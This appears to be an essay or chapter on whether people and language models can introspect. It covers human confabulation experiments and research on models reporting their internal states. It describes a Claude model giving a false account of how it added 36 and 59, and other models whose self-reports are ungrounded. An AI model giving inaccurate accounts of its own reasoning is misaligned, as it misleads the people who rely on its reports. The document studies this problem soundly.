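Nisbett and Wilson also described a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he brushed against a cord and set it swinging. Most people soon tied a weight to one cord and swung it like a pendulum. When asked how they had thought of this, they said things like "It just dawned on me", and fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord, even under persistent questioning.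 Some had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be no help. All of these people said the twirling weight had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

Nisbett and Wilson explain such mistakes with the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may have reached this answer without examining his enjoyment at all, by asking himself why people generally enjoy parties and then checking that his six worst enemies weren't there. If so, an outsider who knew the guest list could have explained his enjoyment just as well.

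To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked women to read a job applicant's file and rate her on four qualities. Some files mentioned that she was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her. The women then said how much each of these facts had influenced their ratings on each quality. Other women, the observers, never saw a file and only said how such facts would influence them. The table gives correlations, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

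| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were right about intelligence, where everyone knows that credentials are supposed to count, but they couldn't tell for the rest. The observers were just as accurate as the readers in both cases. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. This is close to the definition of introspection used here, which also requires something an observer lacks.

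However, these correlations compare averages. Suppose credentials had a large effect on one reader's rating and a small effect on another's, and both reported this correctly. The average of their reports could still match the observers' average guess, even though each reader knew something about herself that the observers didn't. Each woman read only one version of the file, so nobody could work out how much a fact had influenced her in particular.

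Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other weaknesses. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly. The researchers had also questioned people only afterwards, and they accepted that people might do better if told beforehand to attend to how they were thinking.

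### The wrong photograph

We can't tell whether the position of the stockings decided any particular shopper's choice, since some people would have picked the right-hand pair anyway. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to show that the reasons an individual gave could not be the real ones.

In each of fifteen rounds, an experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table for the participant to pick up and explain the choice. But in three of the rounds, he used a conjuring trick with a hidden second card to give the participant the face they had not chosen.

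Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The figure was no higher than 26% even when the researchers counted everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed something. Participants noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Hall (2010) reports the same effect with tastes and smells, where people noticed at most a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

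Participants who didn't notice a swap explained a choice they had never made. Some named a feature that only the face in their hand had, such as dark hair when they had pointed to a blonde. A few gave reasons that fitted only the original face, such as saying she was smiling while they held a picture of a solemn woman. Many reasons were too vague to match either face in particular. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones people gave when there had been no swap. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a swap.

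Johansson and colleagues mention a radical conclusion, that ordinary explanations may be invented too, since the two kinds sound alike. This doesn't follow, because a false memory can sound just like a true one. The participants had also been misled about a fact they had no reason to doubt, namely which woman they had picked. (The researchers think that most people would have seen the swaps immediately if they had been told to look out for them.)

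The experiment does show that people may answer "Why did you choose her?" by looking at the photograph in front of them. When the photographs haven't been swapped, this will often give the right answer, because the features that attract them now are probably the ones that attracted them a few seconds ago. Their report would then be accurate but not grounded, because the choice itself did not cause it.

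### The chicken and the shovel

The most extreme cases of invented explanation come from patients whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. In most people, the left hemisphere produces speech. The left hemisphere receives what the eyes see to the right of their point of focus, and the right hemisphere receives what they see to the left. After the operation, information that reaches one hemisphere mostly stays there.

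Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe a teenage patient known as P.S. in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They briefly showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, and asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken. His left hand pointed to a shovel, which goes with snow. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

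P.S. could truthfully have said that he didn't know why he had pointed to a shovel, because the half of his brain that controlled speech had no access to the reason. In another of Gazzaniga's tests, a patient whose right hemisphere had seen the word "walk" got up and explained that he was going to get a Coke.

Gazzaniga came to believe that everyone's left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes up explanations for whatever the person does. The split-brain cases are weak evidence for this, because the operation cut the connection through which the real reason might have reached speech. P.S. had to guess at his reasons, but people who haven't had the operation may not have to. His case does show that a person can give a prompt, sensible and sincere explanation without access to what caused the response, so how convincing an explanation sounds is a poor guide to whether it is true.

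### Were the shoppers wrong?

Newell and Shanks think psychologists have accepted this kind of evidence too easily. They set out four requirements for a test of awareness. Social pressure and similar influences should not distort the answers, and the question has to be about whatever guided the response. The experimenter should ask it during the task or straight afterwards, and should give people the same cues to help them remember as they had when they responded.

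Newell and Shanks, crediting Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller, argue that the researchers in the stocking experiment asked shoppers about the wrong thing. A shopper might examine the pairs from left to right and prefer each new pair if it is at least as good as the previous one. With four identical pairs, she would choose the one on the far right. She would then be correct in saying that she compared the pairs for quality and paid no attention to position. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views a flat each day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, where it would be odd to say that Thursday had unconsciously influenced the choice.

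This is a good defence of the shopper's denial that position mattered, but a weaker defence of the reason she gave. If she said that the fourth pair was better made than the first, she was wrong. The defence is also a conjecture, since nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs this way. But if they did, their choices were partly reasoned and partly automatic. A shopper would presumably have rejected the last pair if it had a hole in it, so her choice depended on quality, but when the pairs were equally good, an unnoticed preference for the latest one decided it.

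*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. It does seem unfair to expect a shopper to learn by introspection what the researchers learned by comparing 52 people, since she would need to know what she'd have chosen if the stockings had been in a different order. But we can't ignore causes entirely when asking whether a response was reasoned. If Davidson was right that the reason a person acts on is the one that caused her to act, she needs to know something about causes to know her reason.

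Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had answered Nisbett and Wilson more constructively in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They held that people can report what they are attending to, because it is in their short-term memory, but can't report what never got there. Someone working out 7 × 13 in her head might say "seventy, twenty-one, ninety-one" aloud. Reporting each result as it comes up may slow her down a little but doesn't change how she calculates. She can also report these steps well just after finishing. If an experimenter asks her an hour later how she usually multiplies, she no longer has the results in mind and is likely to answer with a general theory.

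Their account predicts that people will have trouble reporting a process that practice has made automatic, because the process no longer leaves intermediate results in short-term memory. It also predicts most of Nisbett and Wilson's findings. The position of the stockings and the swinging of the cord may have affected people who didn't think of them as reasons, so they could only guess when asked about those influences.

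People do seem to show more insight into their own judgements when they are asked better questions. In older studies, experts often described their judgements poorly. For example, 13 stockbrokers rated how much importance they gave each piece of information when picking stocks, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with its actual importance in their choices. Newell and Shanks describe a study by Clare Harries and her colleagues that instead tested whether doctors could recognise their own judgements. Family doctors decided whether to prescribe a drug for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at twelve bar charts showing how much weight different doctors had given to factors such as age and cholesterol, and picked the three most like his or her own. The doctor's own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

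Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence that unconscious influences matter much in decisions. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept many of their criticisms of the tests used to measure awareness, but think Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences. Their objection is reasonable, because people who took a weak test of awareness may still have been unaware of what influenced them.

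### Choosing a home to rent

A fairer test would give each person enough choices to reveal what she in particular cares about. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, gave people 100 choices each. In two studies, participants chose between imaginary rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, they chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Afterwards, participants rated how much weight they had given each feature and said whether they had used short cuts, such as looking only at the most important feature.

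The researchers worked out the real weights from the choices. A simple invented case shows how this is possible. Suppose home A scores 9 for size and 2 for quiet, while home B scores 6 for size and 8 for quiet. Someone who gives size a weight of 0.6 and quiet a weight of 0.4 values them as follows:

- A: 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2
- B: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.8

She will choose B, but someone who looks only at size will choose A. One choice is little evidence of how a person decides, but after 100 choices a computer can find the weights and shortcuts that best fit the person's decisions.

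People knew their own weights well. The correlation between the weights they reported and the weights fitted to their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. The averages were only slightly lower without the people who had used a single feature and so only had to name it. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and senior academics' guesses were the least accurate.

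People were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which short cuts they had and hadn't used, compared with about 17% by chance. Individual accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful did no better than anyone else.

To test whether this accuracy came from introspection, Morris and colleagues used observers, as Nisbett and Bellows had, but gave theirs much more information. Each observer saw all of one person's choices and could earn money by guessing that person's weights correctly. The choosers were still more accurate about themselves, with an average correlation higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

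This is the best evidence so far against the claim that people know no more about their own choices than an observer does. It is limited, though, because the task listed every feature and the experimenters told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson had already said such a warning might help, and shoppers don't normally get one.

A chooser may also know things about herself that observers don't, without having learned them through introspection. For example, a woman who moved house last year to get away from lorries could have said that she hates traffic before making any of the 100 choices. Morris and colleagues found that observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in characteristics such as age. This only partly answers the worry, because people of the same age can feel differently about traffic. Researchers have since run a similar study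 on language models.

### The bat and the ball

Choosing a home is a problem with no right answer. When a problem does have one, a person may feel that her answer needs checking, which gives her another clue to how she reached it.

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1, so

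x + (x + 1) = 1.10,

and *x* is 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents. Shane Frederick made the problem famous in 2005, and Daniel Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that more than half the students who tried it at Harvard, MIT and Princeton said 10 cents.

There are problems with both parts of the usual explanation, which is that "10 cents" comes to mind automatically and that people who say "5 cents" have stopped to check. If this were right, it would be easy to tell which answers were reasoned, because people who said 10 cents would have noticed nothing and people who said 5 would have worked it out.

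In 2013, Wim De Neys, Sandrine Rossi and Olivier Houdé tested whether people who get the bat-and-ball problem wrong notice that their answer is doubtful. They compared the problem with an easy version, in which a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together and the magazine costs $2. Almost everyone got the easy version right, but only about a fifth solved the original. Those who got the original wrong were nearly 100% confident in their answer to the easy version, but only a little over 80% confident in their wrong answer. De Neys believes people often detect that the tempting answer conflicts with the logic of the problem, even when they give that answer anyway.

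Their doubt might have come from the wording instead. "Costs $1 more than the ball" is a more complicated phrase than "costs $2", and people may feel less sure of any answer to a complicated question. In 2016, Eoin Travers, Jonathan Rolison and Aidan Feeney tracked people's mouse cursors as they answered problems of this kind. People who chose the right answer tended to move towards the tempting one first, but those who chose the tempting answer showed no pull towards the right one, and so no sign of conflict.

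In two-response experiments, Valerie Thompson and her colleagues asked people to give the first answer that occurred to them, rate how right it felt, and then take as long as they liked to reconsider. The less right the first answer felt, the longer people spent on it and the more often they changed it. So the feeling has some influence on how much people reconsider their answers, whatever its source.

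Bence Bago and De Neys used this method with the bat-and-ball problem in a series of studies published in 2019. To keep people from working out their first answer, they gave them only a few seconds to respond while remembering a pattern. Most people said 10 cents both times. But many of those who ended with the right answer had already given it as their first answer, so they hadn't needed to correct a wrong one. This is hard to reconcile with the cursor experiment, in which people who answered correctly were drawn to the wrong answer first. A few people may have been quick enough to reason even under these conditions, since checking that 5 cents and $1.05 make $1.10 doesn't take long.

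People who got it right at once often had difficulty explaining why, and could explain it better after they had time to think. If one of them is asked how she got her answer, she may write down the equation and say that she solved it. The equation is correct, but she solved it only after she had the answer. Her reason supports her answer, unlike the one P.S. gave for his shovel, but she may still be wrong about where the answer came from.

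But she now has a reason for her final answer, "5 cents", even though she didn't reach it by reasoning. If the equation had given another number, she would probably have changed her mind, so it would be misleading to call the answer merely automatic. Practice can also make reasoned answers automatic. Esther Boissin and her colleagues reported in 2021 that after a short explanation of the problem, many people who had been getting it wrong solved new versions correctly in their first, hurried response, apparently because they no longer needed to reason through the solution they had just learned.

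A person can therefore take a feeling of doubt as a sign that her answer may be wrong, but not as a sign of how she reached it. She may feel completely sure of a correct answer that occurred to her automatically, yet feel uneasy after a long calculation because she knows that she often makes slips.

### Introspection or a good theory of oneself?

People's reports are most likely to be accurate when someone asks them straight away about considerations they were attending to as they responded. People also do well when the influence is one they would expect, but then an observer may do equally well. They do badly with influences that never struck them as relevant, such as the order of the stockings.

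Nisbett and Wilson suggested asking people for their weights *before* they make any choices, to find out how much of this accuracy comes from introspection. If the woman who hates lorries gives the same weights beforehand as she does afterwards, a good theory of herself is enough to explain why she is right. Morris and colleagues compared people's reports with observers' guesses, but the study of homes would be more informative if it also compared the reports with people's own forecasts. She might expect to care most about size, then keep giving up space for a better kitchen and report this correctly. She might have noticed it from her choices, as an observer could. But if her report were more accurate than both her forecast and the observer's guess, that accuracy would be hard to explain without introspection.

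The observers' results make it likely, but not certain, that people have some introspective access to what they weighed. The case is stronger for thoughts that pass through a person's mind one at a time. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people have a great store of private knowledge, and doubted only that people have access to the processes that connect one thought with the next. They quote an example from the psychologist George Miller, in which a man gives his mother's maiden name at once but, when asked how he came up with it, can say only "I don't know, it just came to me." They use this to show how little people know about their own memory, but the man's answer is also a fairly good report of an automatic response, because he didn't work the name out.

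Someone who has just remembered that 91 isn't prime can say so. Someone who has just worked it out by division can say that she tried 3 and 5 before 7, which nobody watching her could have known. These reports may be wrong about what went on between the thoughts, as Maier's participants were when they said the solution "just dawned" on them. People also easily forget the order of their thoughts. A woman who recalls that 91 isn't prime and then confirms it by finding 7 × 13 has the same factors in mind as a woman who divided first, and an hour later neither may remember whether she found the factors before or after concluding that 91 isn't prime.

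## Can language models report how they reached an answer?

A computer calculates every number a language model uses and can save them all. The numbers are hard to interpret, but researchers can use them to compare a model's account of how it got an answer with at least part of what happened. They have no comparable record of a person's thinking, so they can't see whether someone found the factors of 91 before or after concluding that it isn't prime.

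### Adding 36 and 59

Most people learn at school to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku found the sum without writing out any steps. It ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other found only the last digit, 5, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. The model answered 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

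The last-digit rule works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model also uses it outside ordinary sums, and in one case the rule helped it predict the year 1995 in a journal citation. When the researchers swapped in the rule for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead, so the rule affects the model's output.

The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the sum in this longer conversation, they found the same two calculations as before. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance and so developed its own method. If so, the model based its explanation on a general theory of how sums are done, much as Nisbett and Wilson's man at the party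 based his on a general theory.

This is a single example, from a model that Anthropic has since replaced with much stronger ones. The company also warns that its tracing method captures only a fraction of a model's computation and may introduce artefacts. "How did you get that?" could also be taken as a request to show that the answer is right, which the schoolbook method does. But the reply was mostly wrong as a description of what the model had just done. It would have been closer to say that the model estimated the total and remembered the last digit.

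### Four conditions

A single wrong report doesn't show that models never report correctly. But a correct report might be a lucky imitation of what people say, so researchers need stricter conditions than accuracy. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, proposes four conditions that a model's description of its own internal state must meet:

- **Accuracy:** the description is true.
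- **Grounding:** the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- **Internality:** the state influences the description inside the model, and not by way of text the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers that it is in the state, and does not simply turn the state into words.

Claude's account of its addition fails the first condition. A model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" meets the first condition but probably not the second, because its training taught it to output those words whether or not it had access to its own structure.

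The third condition excludes a model that writes three sentences about the sea for no good reason, rereads them and concludes that it is obsessed with the sea, because anyone else reading the conversation could have concluded the same.

The fourth condition is the hardest to test. Suppose researchers stimulate a model in a way that makes it likely to output the word "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about", as most replies to that question would, and then add "love" because that is now the most likely next word. The reply would be accurate even if nothing in the model had registered the state before it produced the word. Lindsey tries to avoid this problem by asking a question that the stimulated word does not answer, such as whether the model detects anything unexpected. He accepts that this gives only indirect evidence that the condition is met.

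The first two conditions match the requirements for the divider's report "I divided". The definition of introspection used here leaves out the fourth condition, which has caused most of the later disagreement.

### Injecting a concept

To test for grounding, an experimenter has to change the internal state and see whether the report changes with it. Lindsey did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, a long list of numbers called activations represents a token in its context. The experiment has four steps:

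1. The experimenter prompts the model with "Tell me about" and a word such as "ocean", and records the activations just before the reply. Subtracting the average activations for other words leaves a list of numbers that represents the concept, called a concept vector.
2. The experimenter explains to the model that some trials will involve injecting a "thought" into its activations. The question is whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
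3. On injection trials, the experimenter multiplies the concept vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at one layer, just before the question and throughout the reply. On control trials, the experimenter leaves the activations alone.
4. Another language model grades the reply. To count as a success, it must be coherent, report an injected thought and name the right concept, and the report must come before any mention of the concept.

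Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. If "ocean" gives (4, 1, 2) and the average word gives (1, 1, 3), the concept vector is the difference, (3, 0, −1). At strength 2, the experimenter adds twice that vector, (6, 0, −2). The prompt's text doesn't change, so nobody could tell from reading it that the concept was "ocean".

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, succeeded on about 20% of injection trials with the best layer and strength. On 100 control trials, none of the models in public use at the time claimed to detect a thought, though 100 trials can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. A report of an injected thought from one of these models was therefore worth taking seriously, but a denial was much weaker evidence. For example, one model denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

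It also matters whether the model reports a thought before or after writing a word that reveals it. In another trial, the model denied detecting a thought, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and then changed its answer to yes. The trial did not count as a success because the model could have inferred the thought from its own text.

Lindsey tested whether injection makes a model more likely to say yes to anything. With the same vectors injected, the model did not say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. Injection might also push the model to write about the ocean, with "yes" as the easiest way to start. In another version of the prompt, a model that detected nothing had to write about a concept of its choice, so it could answer no and still write about the ocean. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

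The model did much worse when the prompt did not explain the experiment. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes 42% of the time with injection and 20% without, but only 2 of 50 replies gave any sign of introspective awareness. Many of the successful replies also contained details that nobody could check. The model described one injected concept as "overly intense", which may have been an embellishment like those people add when they explain a choice they never made.

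Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the swapped photographs more closely. The experimenter wrote an unsuitable word, "bread", as the model's own reply. When asked about it afterwards, the model replied that the word was an accident. It could have based that answer on the text alone, since "bread" did not fit. But when the experimenter also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that reply, the model replied that the word was intended. The visible text was the same both times, so the difference must have come from the earlier activations. The model's report of where the word came from therefore depended on more than the text, though the experimenter could make that report wrong by altering the activations.

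### Something unusual

In Lindsey's main experiment, the claims "someone has altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tried to separate the two claims by adding a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. A model that can detect interference with its activations should not mistake such a prompt for an injection.

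Two of the tested models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, had behaved much like Claude in the original experiment, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. Both often classified the written instruction as an injected thought. When Singh and colleagues then offered "the prompt has been manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nobody had intervened. They could not test the Claude models this way because only Anthropic has access to the models' activations, so Claude Opus 4.1 might have passed.

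A general alarm combined with an injected tendency to output "ocean" could explain how Claude named the right concept, though the alarm alone could not. The model would first answer yes and then fill in the most likely word. The results with random vectors fit this explanation, since Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought when the vector had no known meaning, and then named words such as "Pennsylvania" with no discernible pattern. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald also found that models can detect that something has changed without reliably identifying what.

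Asking a model *where* the change took place avoids both the tendency to say yes and the tendency to output the injected word. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three models a list of ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with the label of the altered token or "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not get help from its own text. The table gives averages over six kinds of labels, such as digits, letters and shuffled digits.

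| Model | Named the altered token | Answered "none" when nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

A model that picked one of the ten tokens at random would be right 10% of the time. However, Zou and colleagues had kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in earlier trials. The results also varied widely around the averages. With shuffled digits as labels, for example, Llama answered "none" on only 13% of the trials in which nothing had changed.

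An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Zou and colleagues identified 32 heads in the middle layers of each model, about 3–4% of the total, that affect whether the model reports a change. They called these gate heads. One or two heads in a later layer, the router heads, affect which token the model names.

To test these roles, the researchers ran the same prompt with and without an injection and copied the outputs of particular heads from one run into the other. Copying gate-head outputs from the injected run into the uninjected run made the model more likely to report a change that had not happened. Copying them from the uninjected run into the injected run made it more likely to answer "none", even when the router heads still supplied the location. When the gate-head outputs came from a run with an injection at one token and the router-head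 outputs from a run with an injection at another, the model usually named the router heads' token. The reports therefore depended on identifiable parts of the model, and the model could contain information about a change without reporting it.

A simple computation may be enough to locate an injected vector. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector into one of nine sentences and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to identify the sentence. They did this at several stages in the training of OLMo 3 32B, whose developers publish its earlier versions. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

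The probe scored 37.2% even before training, when the model's weights were random. So an injection leaves an easily detected trace, and a model could learn to report it without any broader access to its own workings. Rubin and colleagues infer that success at this task may not extend to explaining how a model reasoned. Their result is also a reason not to read too much into failure, because the fully trained model was right only 37.7% of the time when they injected the vector at a slightly later layer.

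### Predicting one's own behaviour

Models in ordinary use have nothing injected into them, so other researchers have tested whether models have information about their normal behaviour that an observer lacks. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict features of its own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model to predict the same features from records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, takes this as a sign that the first model had access to information that its behaviour alone doesn't provide.

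Singh and colleagues point out that the first model may have been simulating itself. To predict what she would say if asked whether 91 is prime, a woman can ask herself the question and see what answer occurs to her. She will probably predict her answer better than a stranger could, but this does not tell her whether the answer was reasoned, because an automatic answer would come to her just as automatically when she asked herself.

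Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald looked for a similar advantage in 21 open models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so researchers can measure whether it gives "the keys are here" a higher probability than "the keys is here". They can also ask the model which sentence is grammatical. If its answers drew on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of another, very similar model. Song, Hu and Mahowald found no such advantage. The models often answered correctly, but general knowledge of English might explain that.

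The two studies are compatible, since Binder and his colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and her colleagues did not. But training makes the results harder to interpret, because it may give a model a narrow new skill instead of revealing an ability it already had.

Even when a task seems to be about a model's internal states, the model may be able to solve it from the text. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts biofeedback, in which people watch a display of their own heart rate or brain activity. The researchers sorted sentences into two groups by the activations each produced in a model. They then showed the model some labeled examples and had it predict the labels of new sentences, which it did much better than chance.

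The sentences described actions, some of them wrong, such as telling a crying baby "I hate you". In one version of the task, the groups largely matched whether the action was wrong, so a model could predict the label by judging the action. Singh and colleagues also scrambled the moral labels before computing the groups, so that the groups still depended on the activations but no longer on right and wrong. With these groups, the models did little better than always choosing the more common label. In another version, a simple classifier given only the words, before the model had processed them, did at least as well as the model itself.

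Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues that bears more directly on where an answer comes from. For example, a model has stored the fact that the capital of France is Paris, but the prompt contains the false claim that it is Rome. The model has to predict how strongly its internal states favour each answer. Llama 3 70B chose the right category 46% of the time for the stored fact and 54% for the false claim. Classifiers given only the names "France" and "Rome", with no sign that the prompt contained a false claim, scored 50% and 55%. Perhaps the names help because a model's stored facts about common names are harder to override.

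### Hidden preferences

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues avoided such cues by inventing the facts that the models had to report. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between things like flats or holidays on behalf of imaginary characters. The researchers randomly set how much weight each character gave to each of several attributes, and showed the models only examples of the resulting choices. They then asked the models how heavily they had weighted each attribute, much as Morris and colleagues had asked people who chose between homes.

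The correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights fitted to their choices was about 0.5. Training the models on correct reports about some choices raised the correlation to about 0.75 for other choices. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, since a character was as likely to want a noisy flat as a quiet one. But as Plunkett and his colleagues acknowledge, the models may have been reporting information about their preferences that they had stored during training, without monitoring any particular decision.

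Training on correct reports can also make a model accurate for the wrong reason. Suppose a caretaker is asked each day whether the boiler is on, and he answers by looking at the weather. He will usually be right, but if someone switches the boiler off on a cold day, he will still say it is on. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found this kind of mistake in language models and called it causal bypass.

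Tang and colleagues trained models to report the activation of a single neuron, one of the small units that make up a model. The reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers changed the neuron's value, the reports often failed to reflect the change, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had evidently learned to rely on other signals that normally accompany the neuron's activity. Including changed values in the training mostly fixed this problem and also made reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill did not carry over to neurons or layers left out of training, so the models had learned to read particular signals, not to report on themselves better in general.

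Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for signs of grounding in the hidden-preferences experiment. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine, and saved copies of the model during training. The model learned to choose well long before it could describe how it chose. In an early copy, the weights fitted to its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but only about 0.25 with the weights it reported. In a later copy, the first correlation was 0.92 and the second was 0.83, although none of the training involved reports.

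Atkinson and colleagues think the difference lies in where the model stores the preferences. When they removed what it had learned one layer at a time, they found that the later copy depended on layers five or six earlier than the first copy did. Perhaps the parts of a model that put information into words can only use preferences that appear in early enough layers. Another experiment supports this. A smaller model that could not report its preferences accurately did markedly better when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

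To test this, the researchers made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character's preferences from the same examples, and both chose well. The model that started from the later copy gave accurate reports, while the one that started from the early copy did not. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of what it had newly learned contributed to its choices and to its reports. They then compared the two patterns using a measure that is 1 when the patterns match and 0 when they are unrelated.

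The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. In the accurate reporters, they needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to get the same share of the full effect. One would expect this pattern if the same stored preferences produced both the choices and the reports.

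The test does not require anyone to read the reports, so in principle it could work for reports that nobody can check. But the two groups' scores overlap, so a low score is weak evidence that a particular model's reports are ungrounded. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gets the weights right in some other way. All the accurate reporters started from one copy and all the inaccurate ones from another, so some other difference between the copies may have contributed to the result. The preferences were also far simpler than most reasons, since each consisted of five numbers to multiply and add.

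### Is it introspection?

Philosophers disagree about what human introspection is. David Armstrong thought of it as an inner sense that scans the mind, and David Rosenthal holds that people are aware of their mental states by having thoughts about them. On both views, one mental state represents another. Peter Carruthers holds that people mostly learn about their own thoughts by interpreting themselves, as they interpret others. Alex Byrne thinks a person finds out whether she believes it is raining by considering whether it is raining, rather than by inspecting her beliefs.

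Singh and colleagues are concerned with the first kind of view. They argue that a model introspects in this strong sense only if it represents its own representations, and that no test score can prove that it does. If a programmer added a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size, the rule might detect injections reliably. Its output would depend on the model's internal state, but it would not represent that state as a state of the model. Likewise, a model has to use its internal states to classify a film review as favourable, but this isn't called introspection.

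Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. Lindsey counts a report of an internal change as introspective if it is grounded, arises internally and is more than a direct translation of the change into words. Singh and colleagues accept that Lindsey defines his terms by what a model can do and does not claim the stronger kind of introspection for Claude, but they object that a phrase like "introspective awareness" will lead readers to assume Claude has it. The gate heads might be part of the kind of separate monitoring process that Singh and colleagues ask for, or a more complicated version of the programmer's rule.

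Researchers also disagree about how private the access has to be. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan (2025) proposed that a model introspects if an internal state causes an accurate report of it. One of their examples was temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model can write a sentence and infer from its wildness that the temperature is high. Song and colleagues objected that anyone else who read the sentence could infer the same. They suggested that a system introspects only if its method of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

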